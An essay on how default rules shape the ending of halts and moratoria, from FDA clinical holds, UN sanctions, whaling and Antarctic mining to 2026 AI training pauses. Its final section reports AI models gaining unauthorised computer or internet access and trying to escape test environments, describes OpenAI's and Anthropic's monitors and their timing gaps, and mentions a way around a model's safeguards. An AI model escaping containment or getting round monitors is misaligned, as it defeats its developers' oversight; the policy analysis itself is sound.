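The US rule on drug trials, published in the eCFR (the government's online text of its regulations), uses both defaults in turn. A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send its data and study plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It may start 30 days after the FDA receives them, or earlier if the agency agrees, unless the agency orders a clinical hold. After a hold, the company may begin or resume only once the agency says it may.

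The company has to supply the evidence at both stages. The agency can order a hold if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the application contains too little information to assess the risk, so a company cannot safely leave out bad results and wait for the 30 days to pass. To get a hold lifted, it must correct the problems the agency identified or satisfy the agency in some other way.

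A trial can begin if the regulator does nothing, but once the regulator has imposed a hold, doing nothing keeps the trial stopped. The regulator must answer within 30 days after the company has responded to every issue in the order, but the hold doesn't expire if the regulator misses this deadline, so the company still may not go ahead.

In its 1987 *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the FDA defended the procedure partly by arguing that reviewers have little time to decide whether a study should begin or continue. One commenter on the proposal accepted immediate holds to protect volunteers but wanted all other holds to wait until the company had used up its appeals. The current rule has no such delay. An official can order a hold by telephone, though the agency normally tries to settle the matter with the company first. The company gets written reasons within 30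 days and can ask the agency to reconsider.

An AI regulator could copy much of this. It could require a safety case before every large run, allow the run after a fixed period, and treat a missing or inadequate case as a reason to stop it. Because a hold applies to particular studies, a company that fixes a fault can resume its own trial without having to get its competitors' holds lifted too.

Letting work begin after 30 days unless the regulator objects is riskier for AI than for drug trials, for two reasons. Drug trial volunteers have agreed to take part, and the first trials usually involve few people, whereas an escaped model could harm people who had never heard of the training run. The rule also leads to good decisions only if someone at the regulator has read the application. A new AI agency with a dozen qualified reviewers might let a dangerous run begin because nobody had finished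 reading the application.

The procedure also avoids deadlock because one official, usually the head of the division that reviews the drug, makes the decision without a vote. A single government could do the same for an AI halt, but rival governments are unlikely to trust one another's officials with the decision.

### Silence under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lets one country restrict an AI system and treats the other countries' silence as agreement. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, if a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act, it gives the company at most 15 working days to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company doesn't take adequate action, the authority must provisionally restrict the system in its own country. It then notifies the other member states and the Commission, giving its evidence and the company's reply.

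The others have three months to object, or 30 days if the case concerns a practice the Act bans outright. If nobody objects, the measure is "deemed justified", and authorities throughout the EU must make sure the system is restricted in their own markets too. The government that wants the restriction has to supply the evidence, but its opponents have to act to stop it, which is the combination in the bottom right of the first table.

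A single objection is enough to trigger a review, but it does not end the restriction. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 81*, the Commission consults the country and the company, then decides whether the measure is justified within six months of the original notification, or 60 days for a banned practice. If it approves the measure, every member state must take appropriate restrictive action. If it does not, the country that imposed the measure must withdraw it. Article 81 sets no default if the Commission misses its deadline, so the provisional measure would presumably stay in force.

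None of this could stop a training run, because the procedure covers only systems that are on the market or in service. It also no longer applies in the ordinary way to many of the best-known products. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority that suspects such a system of breaking the Act can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

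The same 2026 law shows that the effect of a default depends on how hard it is to override. The law gives the Commission a five-year power to change or add to certain parts of the AI Act. The power renews automatically for another five years unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU, where the member governments vote, objects at least three months before the end. Either institution can also revoke it at any time without the other's agreement. Although this power continues by default, it is much easier for legislators to end than an American national emergency, which lapses by default.

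### The reverse veto

When governments must decide together, a default can give one of them control over the result. The UN Security Council needs the votes of nine of its 15 members to adopt sanctions, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq and set no end date. Lifting the sanctions required another Council decision, so any one permanent member could keep them in place with a veto.

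In 1993 the legal scholar David Caron called this the "reverse veto", which stops the Council from ending or changing a measure it has already adopted. A government that agrees to sanctions for a limited purpose might therefore find that another government can keep them in place for a different one. Caron suggested that the resolution creating a measure could include an easier voting rule for ending it.

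Iraq also carried the burden of proof. In 1991 the Council said it would lift the ban on Iraqi exports once it agreed that Iraq had met its demands on weapons of mass destruction and long-range missiles. But in 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq complied on weapons. As a permanent member, the United States could veto a decision to lift the ban, so Iraq had less to gain from cooperating.

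American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. Iraq had done so secretly, kept few records, and lied to inspectors about other programs, so it could not prove that the weapons were gone. The trade ban lasted until May 2003, after an invasion had removed the government. Iraq is an extreme case, and its own deception did much to prolong the sanctions. Still, a company that had fixed its model could be in a similar position if it lacked records that outsiders could check, or if one government wanted the halt for reasons unrelated to safety.

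The long sanctions on Iraq helped persuade the UN Security Council to put end dates on later ones. In May 2000 it banned arms sales to Ethiopia and Eritrea for 12 months, then let the ban lapse. An end date shifts the veto from permanent members who want to keep the sanctions to those who want them to end. In August 2023, 13 of the 15 members voted to renew sanctions connected with the conflict in Mali and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal, so the sanctions ended.

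The UN measures against North Korea used both defaults. The sanctions have no end date, but the panel of experts that monitored them needed a new mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, again with 13 members in favor. The panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions stayed in force, but there was less independent information about who was breaking them. The same could happen to a training halt if it continued by default but its inspectors' mandate did not.

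Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would give the United States and China reverse vetoes over its main limits, because changing them takes consensus. Either government could keep a ban on a certain kind of training for commercial reasons, even if the other came to believe that the training was safe. An end date would instead let either government abandon the limits by refusing to renew them. Caron's solution avoids both problems, but the two governments might never sign a treaty that let others outvote them.

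### How the EU moved the burden of the vote

The EU recently changed which side has to win a vote while the dispute was still going on. It froze the assets of Russia's central bank in 2022, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. All 27 member states had to agree to renew the freeze every six months (Kreilinger 2025, *Article 122 TFEU*), so any one of them could have ended it. The central bank could then have moved its money back to Russia, which would have been hard to reverse.

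No government ended the EU's sanctions on Russia by blocking their renewal, but the threat of doing so gave leverage. In January 2025, Hungary held up the renewal until the European Commission gave it assurances about energy supplies.

On 12 December 2025 the Council of the EU prohibited transfers of the assets under a different part of the EU treaties, an article on economic emergencies. Decisions under this article need only a qualified majority, normally at least 15 states with 65% of the EU's population. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025) has no expiry date, although it calls its measures temporary. They are to end once Russia has stopped the war, it has paid reparations on the scale the regulation requires, and its actions have "objectively ceased" to pose a serious risk to the European economy.

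The regulation provides for the Council to amend it when these conditions are met. Kreilinger reads this as requiring a Commission proposal and another qualified majority. The Commission must review the regulation every year, for the first time by 31 December 2026, but the freeze does not depend on the result. If the Commission proposes nothing, or too few governments agree that the conditions are met, the assets stay frozen.

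| | Until December 2025 | Since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| If the Council does nothing | Freeze ends after six months | Freeze continues |
| To keep the freeze | All 27 states must agree | No vote needed |
| To end the freeze | One state refuses to renew | Commission proposes, qualified majority agrees |

The EU changed the default and the voting threshold together. If it had made the freeze permanent but required all 27 states to agree to lift it, it would have replaced Hungary's veto with a power for any single member to keep the freeze in place. Requiring only a qualified majority avoids this, although a large enough minority can still block lifting the freeze.

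Under the regulation, anyone who asks a court to enforce a claim affected by the freeze must prove that the regulation does not prohibit payment. This burden of proof has no effect on how many governments must vote to end the freeze.

A council running an AI halt might be tempted to do something similar. Suppose each renewal needed every member's agreement, and one government threatened to let the halt lapse. The others might look for another legal power to continue it by majority vote. That would keep the halt in place, but governments that had agreed to it because they could end it would have good reason to feel cheated, and they might refuse to join the next one.

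Kreilinger reports that Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta added a statement that the decision should not set a precedent for avoiding unanimity. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, called the decision unlawful. *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) argues that the freeze is permanent in practice and mainly a matter of foreign policy, so the Council had no right to adopt it by majority under an economic article.

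Russia's central bank has made a similar argument in court. It asked the EU's General Court to review the regulation, claiming among other things that the Council needed unanimity (O'Kane, 2026, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*). If the court annulled the regulation on that ground, keeping the assets frozen could once again require 27 governments to agree every six months.

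## What happened when other moratoria reached their end date

Governments and scientists have also halted genetic experiments, whaling and mining because they suspected a danger. Barnett sorted such moratoria into those that ended quickly and those that became indefinite bans, but this does not show how much the default affected the outcome. Several lasted long past their intended end date, and the ban on mining in Antarctica, which many people expect to expire in 2048, has no expiry date.

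### Pauses that scientists called themselves

In July 1974 eleven American biologists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms. They feared, among other things, that bacteria carrying genes from animal viruses might spread to people. The biologists set no end date, but asked colleagues to wait until scientists understood the hazards better or had ways to stop the organisms spreading. They also called for an international meeting early the next year.

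About 140 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could go ahead, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments, and that a few kinds of experiment should stay off limits. The pause had lasted seven months. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines for its grantees in June 1976 and began relaxing them in 1978, as the dangers began to look smaller than people had feared.

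If the Asilomar meeting had ended in disagreement, each laboratory would have decided for itself whether to resume the research. The pause therefore had a permissive default in practice, even though it was tied to a condition.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a three-month halt to the riskier recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied it. The board needed longer, so the council added three months. In February 1977, after receiving the board's report, the council let the work go ahead under the NIH guidelines and some extra local rules.

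The pause on bird flu research was meant to last 60 days but lasted about a year. Two teams had altered the H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. On 20 January 2012, 39 researchers announced that they would stop such work to allow time for public discussion. When the 60 days ran out in March, a World Health Organization meeting had already backed a longer pause, and several governments still hadn't decided what precautions to require. The researchers declared the pause over on 23 January 2013.

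Even then, they ended it only in part, telling colleagues not to restart in countries that had not yet settled the conditions for the work. Those countries included the United States, whose government published its funding rules the next month.

The flu research did not resume on day 61, even though the default allowed it. Flu researchers depend on public money and public trust, and restarting before their funders were ready would have put both at risk. A company that has its own money and is racing a competitor may restart sooner.

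### A funding pause with no end date

The US government went further in October 2014, after a run of accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped funding new studies that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. This is often called gain-of-function research. The pause was to last until the government adopted a policy on such work, so it would continue if officials did nothing. Ending it required a decision by federal agencies but no vote.

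The pause initially stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later exempted ten of them. On 19 December 2017 the US health department published a framework under which a panel would review the riskiest proposals before the department funded them. The NIH lifted the pause the same day, three years and two months after it began.

In 2024 the White House issued a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order suspending federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research at least until officials had revised or replaced that policy. The order's only deadline gave officials 120 days to do so. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy, but missing it did not end the suspension. Like the original pause, the order keeps the restriction in place by default.

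### Switzerland's five-year moratorium

In November 2005, Swiss voters approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops, with 55.6% in favor, according to Times Higher Education (2005). Parliament has since extended it five times. It now runs until the end of 2030, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms* by the SECB, the expert committee that advises the Swiss government on biosafety.

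This is the milder kind of permissive default. The law bars officials from authorising the crops before a set date (Food Compliance International, *GMO ban extended for two more years*, 2024). If parliament let the date pass, a seed company could apply for permission but might not get it. To keep the ban in place, both chambers have to pass an extension, which needs only an ordinary majority.

The reasons for waiting have changed over the years. The Swiss government's *GMO-free agriculture* says that, before the 2005 vote, supporters argued that scientists needed time to do the missing research. The government then sought three more years so that a national research programme could finish "without political pressure", according to its *Extension of moratorium “For GMO-free agriculture”*. In 2012 the programme reported that it had found no evidence that genetically modified crops harmed health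 or the environment.

Parliament extended the moratorium anyway. The government later sought to extend it again to 2021, mainly because it was unsure how farmers could grow modified and ordinary crops side by side. By then, demand for the crops was a bigger issue than their safety. The Swiss Federal Office for the Environment's *Legal bases and requirements* says the government would draft the necessary rules if consumers became more willing to accept the crops and farmers showed real interest.

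When parliament extended the moratorium to 2025, it told the government to propose by mid-2024 a way to authorise new breeding techniques, such as gene editing, based on their risk, as the article *Gene Technology Act* reports. In September 2024 the government announced that it would draft a special law. It planned to send the bill to parliament in early 2026, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss GMO moratorium to be extended by two years* (2024).

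A parliamentary committee wanted to extend the Swiss moratorium on genetic engineering to the end of 2027, but the government argued for 2030 and won. The lower house agreed by 153 votes to 42, with one abstention, according to Bluewin's *National Council wants to extend genetic engineering moratorium by five years*. In the Senate, no one voted against it and two members abstained, according to Swissinfo.

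The original reason has largely gone and the restriction remains, which fits the definition of entrenchment. But supporters had to make a fresh case each time, as the liberal argument requires, and they kept winning. Their 78% of the votes cast in the lower house would have fallen just short of the 80% that Ackerman wanted for long emergencies, but would have met most other thresholds.

The moratorium is also less restrictive than it sounds. Researchers may run field trials, and shops may sell modified food that the authorities have approved, so scientists can keep learning about the crops and shoppers lose little. An AI halt that stopped research runs as well as commercial ones would be more disruptive and let researchers learn less, and its supporters might find it harder to win five renewals.

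### A whaling ban that needs three quarters of the votes to lift

Since the ban on commercial whaling began, its opponents have had to win a vote to lift it. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), whose member governments set catch limits under a 1946 treaty, voted 25 to 7 to cut all commercial limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Paragraph 10(e) of the IWC's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) applies the zero limit to that season "and thereafter", and commits the members to assess its effects by 1990 and consider setting other limits. It doesn't say what happens if they can't agree on other limits, so the limit stays at zero.

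Supporters of whaling need three quarters of the votes cast to change the whaling ban. They also needed a method for calculating how many whales it would be safe to kill. The International Whaling Commission's (IWC) scientists spent more than eight years developing one, and the members accepted it in 1994. But according to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, the members had also agreed not to lift the ban until they had a scheme for inspecting the hunt.

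They argued about that scheme for more than a decade and could not settle how many foreign observers should go to sea, who should pay for them, or how to trace whale meat on the market. In 2004 the chair circulated a package under which the ban would end on a fixed day, but whaling would be limited to national waters for perhaps the first five years. Some governments thought the proposed checks were too weak, and some objected to any link between agreeing on the scheme and ending the ban. By 2007 the talks had stalled, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *67th Meeting of the International Whaling Commission (IWC67)* (2018) recounts.

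The ban now in effect depended on a condition, and meeting that condition also required members' votes. A government that opposed all whaling could therefore help preserve the ban by never accepting an inspection scheme, without having to show that any whale population was still in danger. The same could happen to an AI halt that lasted until a council approved a testing standard.

Three votes give an idea of how far each side was from the majority it needed.

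| Vote | For | Against | Three quarters of votes cast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005: Japan's inspection scheme, which would have lifted the ban | 23 | 29 | 39 |
| 2006: declaration critical of the ban | 33 | 32 | 49 |
| 2018: Japan's package to allow some commercial whaling | 27 | 41 | 51 |

The 2006 declaration was a resolution, which needs only a simple majority and cannot change catch limits. In *Closing Statement to 58th Annual Meeting International Whaling Commission*, Japan's commissioner, Morimoto, celebrated it as endorsing the view that the moratorium was "no longer necessary". The ban stayed in force because its opponents were 16 votes short of lifting it.

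In 2018 the countries that wanted to resume commercial whaling could not win even a simple majority. Japan announced in December that it would leave the whaling convention. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2018) complained that members had never properly considered changing the moratorium, despite their duty to do so by 1990. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

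After leaving the International Whaling Commission (IWC), Japan resumed commercial whaling only in its own waters. It stopped hunting in the Antarctic, where it had been killing whales under an exemption for research. In *Statement from Japan Regarding Japan's Withdrawal from IWC* (2020), the Government of Japan promised to set catch limits by a method that the IWC had accepted in 1994 but never used, and to take only three species. Japan added a fourth, the fin whale, in 2024, and it did not need other governments' approval because it had left the whaling convention.

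Other countries had avoided the ban much earlier. Norway and Russia objected to paragraph 10(e) in time, so it does not bind them. Iceland left in 1992 and rejoined in 2002 with a reservation that in effect gave it its own end date for the ban. Iceland would allow no commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the inspection scheme were making progress. It resumed whaling in 2006. Norway and Iceland together caught 844 of the 1,713 whales that governments reported killing in 2015, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 October 2016* (2016).

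But 1,713 is far fewer than the nearly 70,000 whales that hunters killed each year in the 1960s. Some of the decline came before the ban, because whalers were running out of whales. Still, a restrictive default with loopholes has prevented most commercial whaling for 40 years, and anyone who thinks whales needed the protection will consider that a success.

Opponents of the whaling ban keep trying to lift it. At the IWC's 2024 meeting in Peru, they withdrew a resolution to do so, according to OceanCare's *IWC meeting strengthens whaling moratorium*. Kessler's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that a resolution to open a path back to commercial whaling was also withdrawn on 2 October 2026, the last day of the meeting in Hobart, Australia. Governments on the other side, which want a whale sanctuary in the South Atlantic, again failed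 to get it approved in Hobart.

### The Antarctic mining ban and the year 2048

In 1977 the governments that manage Antarctica under the Antarctic Treaty asked their citizens not to mine there while they negotiated rules for mining. They finished the rules in June 1988, after six years of formal talks. The agreement would have allowed mining under strict regulation, but it could take effect only if every country with a territorial claim joined. Australia and France decided not to join and pushed for a ban instead.

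Governments agreed to ban mining in Antarctica in a 1991 protocol that came into force in 1998. The ban has no end date, although many people believe it expires in 2048, as the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection* (2016) explains. The rules for amending it change that year. Until then, removing the ban requires the agreement of all the Consultative Parties, the countries with a vote in running Antarctica. After that, any one of them can call a conference to review the protocol.

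Article 25, in the Centre for International Law's *1991 Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991), sets out what such a conference would have to do to allow mining:

- It must pair any change to the ban with a binding set of rules for deciding whether mining is acceptable and on what terms.
- A majority of all parties must adopt the change, including three quarters of the countries that were Consultative Parties when the protocol was adopted. There were 26, so at least 20 must agree.
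- Three quarters of the current Consultative Parties must then ratify it, including all 26 of the original ones.

Any of the 26 could therefore block mining by refusing to ratify. But Article 25 limits that veto. If a change has not come into force three years after the conference adopts it, any party may announce that it is leaving the protocol, and its withdrawal takes effect two years later. A country that wanted to mine could thus leave in about 2053 at the earliest, and only if it had first persuaded at least 19 of the others to support a change.

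Nobody has tested any of this. The parties reaffirmed the ban as recently as 2023, according to CSIS's *The Structural Barriers to Resource Extraction in Antarctica*. Mining under a moving ice sheet would be so difficult and expensive that few companies have wanted to try, so the ban's members have given up very little so far. Members of an AI halt would give up a great deal from the first day, and a government might not wait 50 years for the chance to call a conference.

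### How much the default explains

| Moratorium | Planned end or review | If nobody acted | Needed to change that | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Meeting in early 1975 | Each laboratory decides | Agreement among scientists | Containment rules after 7 months |
| H5N1 transmission, 2012 | 60 days | Research may resume | Agreement among the researchers | Ended after a year, later in the US |
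| Swiss modified crops, 2005 | Five years | Growers may apply | Majority in both chambers | Five extensions, now to 2030 |
| US gain-of-function funding, 2014 | None | Pause continues | Agencies adopt a policy | Review framework after 3 years 2 months |
| Commercial whaling, 1986 | Review by 1990 | Ban continues | Three quarters of votes cast | In force after 40 years |
| Antarctic mining, 1998 | Review possible from 2048 | Ban continues | Unanimity until 2048 | In force after 28 years |

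Restrictions with restrictive defaults have not always lasted longer than others. The two oldest restrictions still in force, on whaling and Antarctic mining, both have restrictive defaults, and the two shortest pauses do not. But a Swiss moratorium with a permissive default has already lasted more than six times as long as an American pause with a restrictive one.

When the six cases are ranked from longest to shortest by how long they have lasted so far, the three with a restrictive default come first, second and fourth. By a rough calculation, if the default had no effect on length, three cases picked at random would rank at least that high in 2 of the 20 possible selections, or 10% of the time. This is weak evidence that the default matters, and it depends on how the 1974 pause is classified. The pause had a stated condition for ending it, and if it counts as restrictive, the chance of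 a gap at least this large rises to 6 in 15, or 40%.

Selection bias is a bigger problem with these cases than chance. People remember a moratorium if it was the first of its kind or caused a long fight, but they mostly forget one that expired on schedule when few people cared. Any list of famous cases therefore probably makes end dates look less effective than they are.

The default also reflected how much support a restriction had when it began. The governments that run Antarctica agreed unanimously to ban mining and have kept reaffirming the ban, so they would surely have renewed it if they had needed to. Swiss politicians had a narrow referendum result and uncertain science, which made a five-year limit easier to win support for. If restrictive defaults go with strong support, restrictions that have them will tend to last longer even if the default itself has no effect.

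The votes in each case can help show whether a different default would have changed the result. With majorities like those of 2025, Switzerland's moratorium would have continued under either default. In Antarctica, nobody has proposed an amendment that divides the parties, so there is no such vote to examine.

The whaling ban, by contrast, would probably have ended under a permissive default, even with the same members and the same votes. Its supporters had 29 votes in 2005, 32 in 2006 and 41 in 2018. If they had needed a three-quarters vote to renew the ban, they would have fallen short each time, just as their opponents fell short of lifting it. For much of the past 20 years, neither side in the International Whaling Commission has had enough votes to win, so the default has decided the outcome.

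It is doubtful, though, that the votes would have been the same. Some governments voted against Japan's packages because of particular terms, and might have accepted others. Supporters of the ban might have allowed a small coastal hunt in exchange for a renewal if all protection had been about to end. Both sides also had reason to recruit friendly countries into the IWC, and a different default would have changed how hard each tried. Still, this is the only one of the six cases where the record gives a real reason to think the default mattered.

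None of these moratoria covered a technology changing as fast as AI. A whale population takes decades to recover, and a Swiss farmer who waits five years for a new kind of maize loses a modest amount of income. If AI methods kept improving threefold a year, the same chips would be about 30 times as effective for training after a halt as long as the American gain-of-function pause. A review after five or eight years was soon enough for whaling and crop research but would come far too late for AI.

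The length of a moratorium doesn't show whether it was right. The 1974 recombinant DNA pause looks short and sensible partly because the technology turned out to be safer than its critics feared. Virologists still disagree about whether the gain-of-function pause prevented any harm or only delayed useful work.

### Whether the next set of rules was ready

In four cases, people went back to work when they knew the rules they would be working under, a pattern that is better supported than the contrast between defaults. Containment levels replaced the recombinant DNA pause, a city ordinance replaced the Cambridge moratorium, and national conditions replaced the bird flu pause, country by country. The NIH lifted its funding pause on the day the review framework appeared.

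Scientists resumed work before the rules were complete. They followed the Asilomar conference's provisional recommendations for the sixteen months until the NIH issued its guidelines.

Restrictions stayed in place where the rules needed to replace them were missing, even after the science had moved in favor of lifting them. The Swiss research programme reported in 2012, but the government still had no agreed rules for keeping crops apart, and later had none for gene editing. The IWC had a method for setting safe catches in 1994 but never had a scheme for inspecting them. For the same reason, the 2025 suspension of gain-of-function funding continued past the deadline for its replacement. This pattern holds under both defaults, so it is more useful than a count of years.

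On this evidence, a council that spent its 90 days only on testing AI models would be unprepared on day 90, even if the results were good. It would know more about the danger but still not have worked out what a company must do before starting a training run.

Having rules ready is not enough, however. Governments finished an agreement on Antarctic mining in 1988, then dropped it in favor of a ban. The American policy of 2024 was a day from taking effect when the president ordered a replacement. Opposition to lifting a restriction can also delay the rules themselves. Governments that opposed whaling had no reason to hurry the inspection scheme, and Swiss politicians felt little pressure from farmers to write rules for crops that shoppers did not want. The missing rules were therefore partly a result of that opposition, not an independent cause of the delay.

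Another explanation fits the six cases equally well. The pauses ended where a small group of researchers or a few federal agencies could adopt the new rules, and those still in force need a parliament or dozens of governments to agree. The two explanations cannot be separated using only six cases, and they may both be true, since rules are easier to finish when fewer people have to approve them. If the number of approvers does matter, an AI halt ordered by one government would be more likely to end in an orderly way than one that needed the United States and China to agree.

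The pattern also fails when rivals are involved. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a treaty. The American commitment was for one year. President Eisenhower extended it to the end of 1959, then announced that the country was free to resume testing but would give notice first. After the commitment lapsed, the United States still did not test for another 20 months.

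Negotiators had not agreed on a treaty when the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on 1 September 1961, two days after announcing that it would. It carried out dozens of tests that autumn, including the largest man-made explosion in history. It could hardly have done this without preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed testing two weeks after the first Soviet test. No treaty replaced the moratorium until 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned tests everywhere except underground.

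## How AI pauses imposed so far have ended

Nobody has yet ordered a halt like the one in the opening example. OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government imposed the AI pauses of 2026, and each could end its own pause alone, without a vote.

The pauses also stopped different activities. A company builds a large model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a very large collection of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, it learns by attempting tasks and getting a score for each attempt. Deployment comes later, when customers or the company's own staff use the model. A company can pause one of these activities and continue the others, so a headline about paused training may refer to a much smaller restriction than the halts campaigners want.

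The training pauses between July and October followed incidents in which AI models got into computer systems, or onto the internet, without authorisation.

### OpenAI's two-week pause

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its engineers used the time to test the security of its research systems and to monitor more of what the models did. Smaller training runs and work on products continued. According to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

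OpenAI described its two-week pause only after it had ended, so outsiders had no chance to argue for a longer one. They also could not tell whether OpenAI had set the limit in advance or had needed two weeks to finish the work.

OpenAI's written internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, committed the company to pause development once a model reached a "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, Forlini reports. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached that level. It restarted work on Astra gradually, and many training runs and tests stayed off until engineers had moved them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. This was a restrictive default on a small scale, with OpenAI deciding when each part of the work was ready to restart.

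The pause did not keep Astra from customers for long. OpenAI had launched it as GPT-6 Astra by 11 September (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*), within five weeks of the finding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in August that new models would still come out soon and that the pause would affect later ones (Liu, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*).

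OpenAI left only its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold, with no end date, while smaller runs and tests produced more evidence that its models behaved as intended. It set no public standard for how much evidence would be enough. It is unclear whether that run has begun. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models in October, after a second pause, but that training may not have included the largest run.

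Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, approved of an open-ended approach, arguing that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than fix a delay in advance, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This amounts to a condition-based halt in which the company judges whether the condition is met and loses money until the halt ends. Liu reports that online commenters asked what evidence anyone outside OpenAI could check. One suspected that companies might start blaming safety for training runs that had gone badly, which would be hard for outsiders to disprove.

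### A restrictive default that takes 30 minutes

The same announcement included a rule for when staff can't decide. OpenAI's monitoring system looks for signs that a model is trying to get unauthorised access, steal data or defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within the next 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

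An unresolved alert therefore stops the work, just as an unresolved vote would keep a halt in place under a restrictive default. But a mistaken stop does much less harm. A team that stops one training run without good reason loses some hours and can restart it the same day, while a council that wrongly keeps a worldwide halt may need ten votes to lift it.

The rule has two weak points. The activity can continue for about an hour between detection and the pause, because the alert may take 30 minutes and staff then have up to 30 more to act. The pause also depends on people doing what OpenAI expects. Nolan (2026) describes it as automatic in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, but according to OpenAI, the teams have to stop the work themselves.

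Anthropic's monitor works in the opposite order. When it detects an attempt to escape a test environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. This gives a model less time to do damage, but every false alarm interrupts a task. The drawback of OpenAI's system is that it adds roughly 20% to the computation needed to run the models it monitors.

### The 11-day halt in September

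OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again on 20 September and gave no end date. A spokesperson said training would resume only when the company was confident that it had additional safeguards and alignment in place, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Alignment here means that a model behaves as its developers intend. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI later resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models, so the halt had also covered internal use.

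OpenAI restarted training on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes the evidence behind that decision. OpenAI cut the training systems off from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of them. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before restarting.

This is useful evidence about containment. It shows that OpenAI searched hard for flaws, but not how many remained. It is much weaker evidence about alignment, the other half of the company's condition, because a model that cannot get out may be one that would if it could, and the danger returns if a later model finds a way.

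No independent party appears to have confirmed that OpenAI was ready. METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system in a separate review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had patched all the ones that affected its production safeguards, but on 22 October the two groups said they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, 22 days after training resumed. The delay was twice as long as the halt itself. A regulator who relied on OpenAI's announcements would have believed for those three weeks that the halt was still in force.

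### Anthropic's partial pause

Anthropic's summer pause was narrower. After its own incidents, it stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones. It also paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the sets of tasks on which models practise, for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed this on 31 August, when most of the training had resumed under new monitoring. Some high-risk environments stayed paused until staff could review them by hand, and others until a better monitor was available.

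Anthropic had tried something similar in April, when it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month while engineers rebuilt the system that ran them. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments and reinstated each of those only after fixing it. Deciding on each environment separately has an advantage over a single decision to resume everything, because a developer can reinstate the harmless ones without first resolving a dispute over another or reinstating that one too.

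The quality of the review still matters. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer than they should have been. It later admitted that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment as severe as the incidents revealed. A safety case that relied on those audits would have had the same gap. This counts against any rule that treats a clean audit as enough to resume training, whichever default the rule sets.

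Anthropic's written promises did not predict what it would do. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that in February the company removed a commitment to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. By August it had paused part of its training anyway. A company can evidently pause without a rule requiring it and can delete such a rule when it becomes inconvenient.

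### The government order that took models offline

The only binding restriction among these pauses applied to deployment. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls that took two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who opposed the order, reported a week later in *AI #173* that the government had learned from Amazon of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. By his account, the government said the model could return once Anthropic had fixed the problem.

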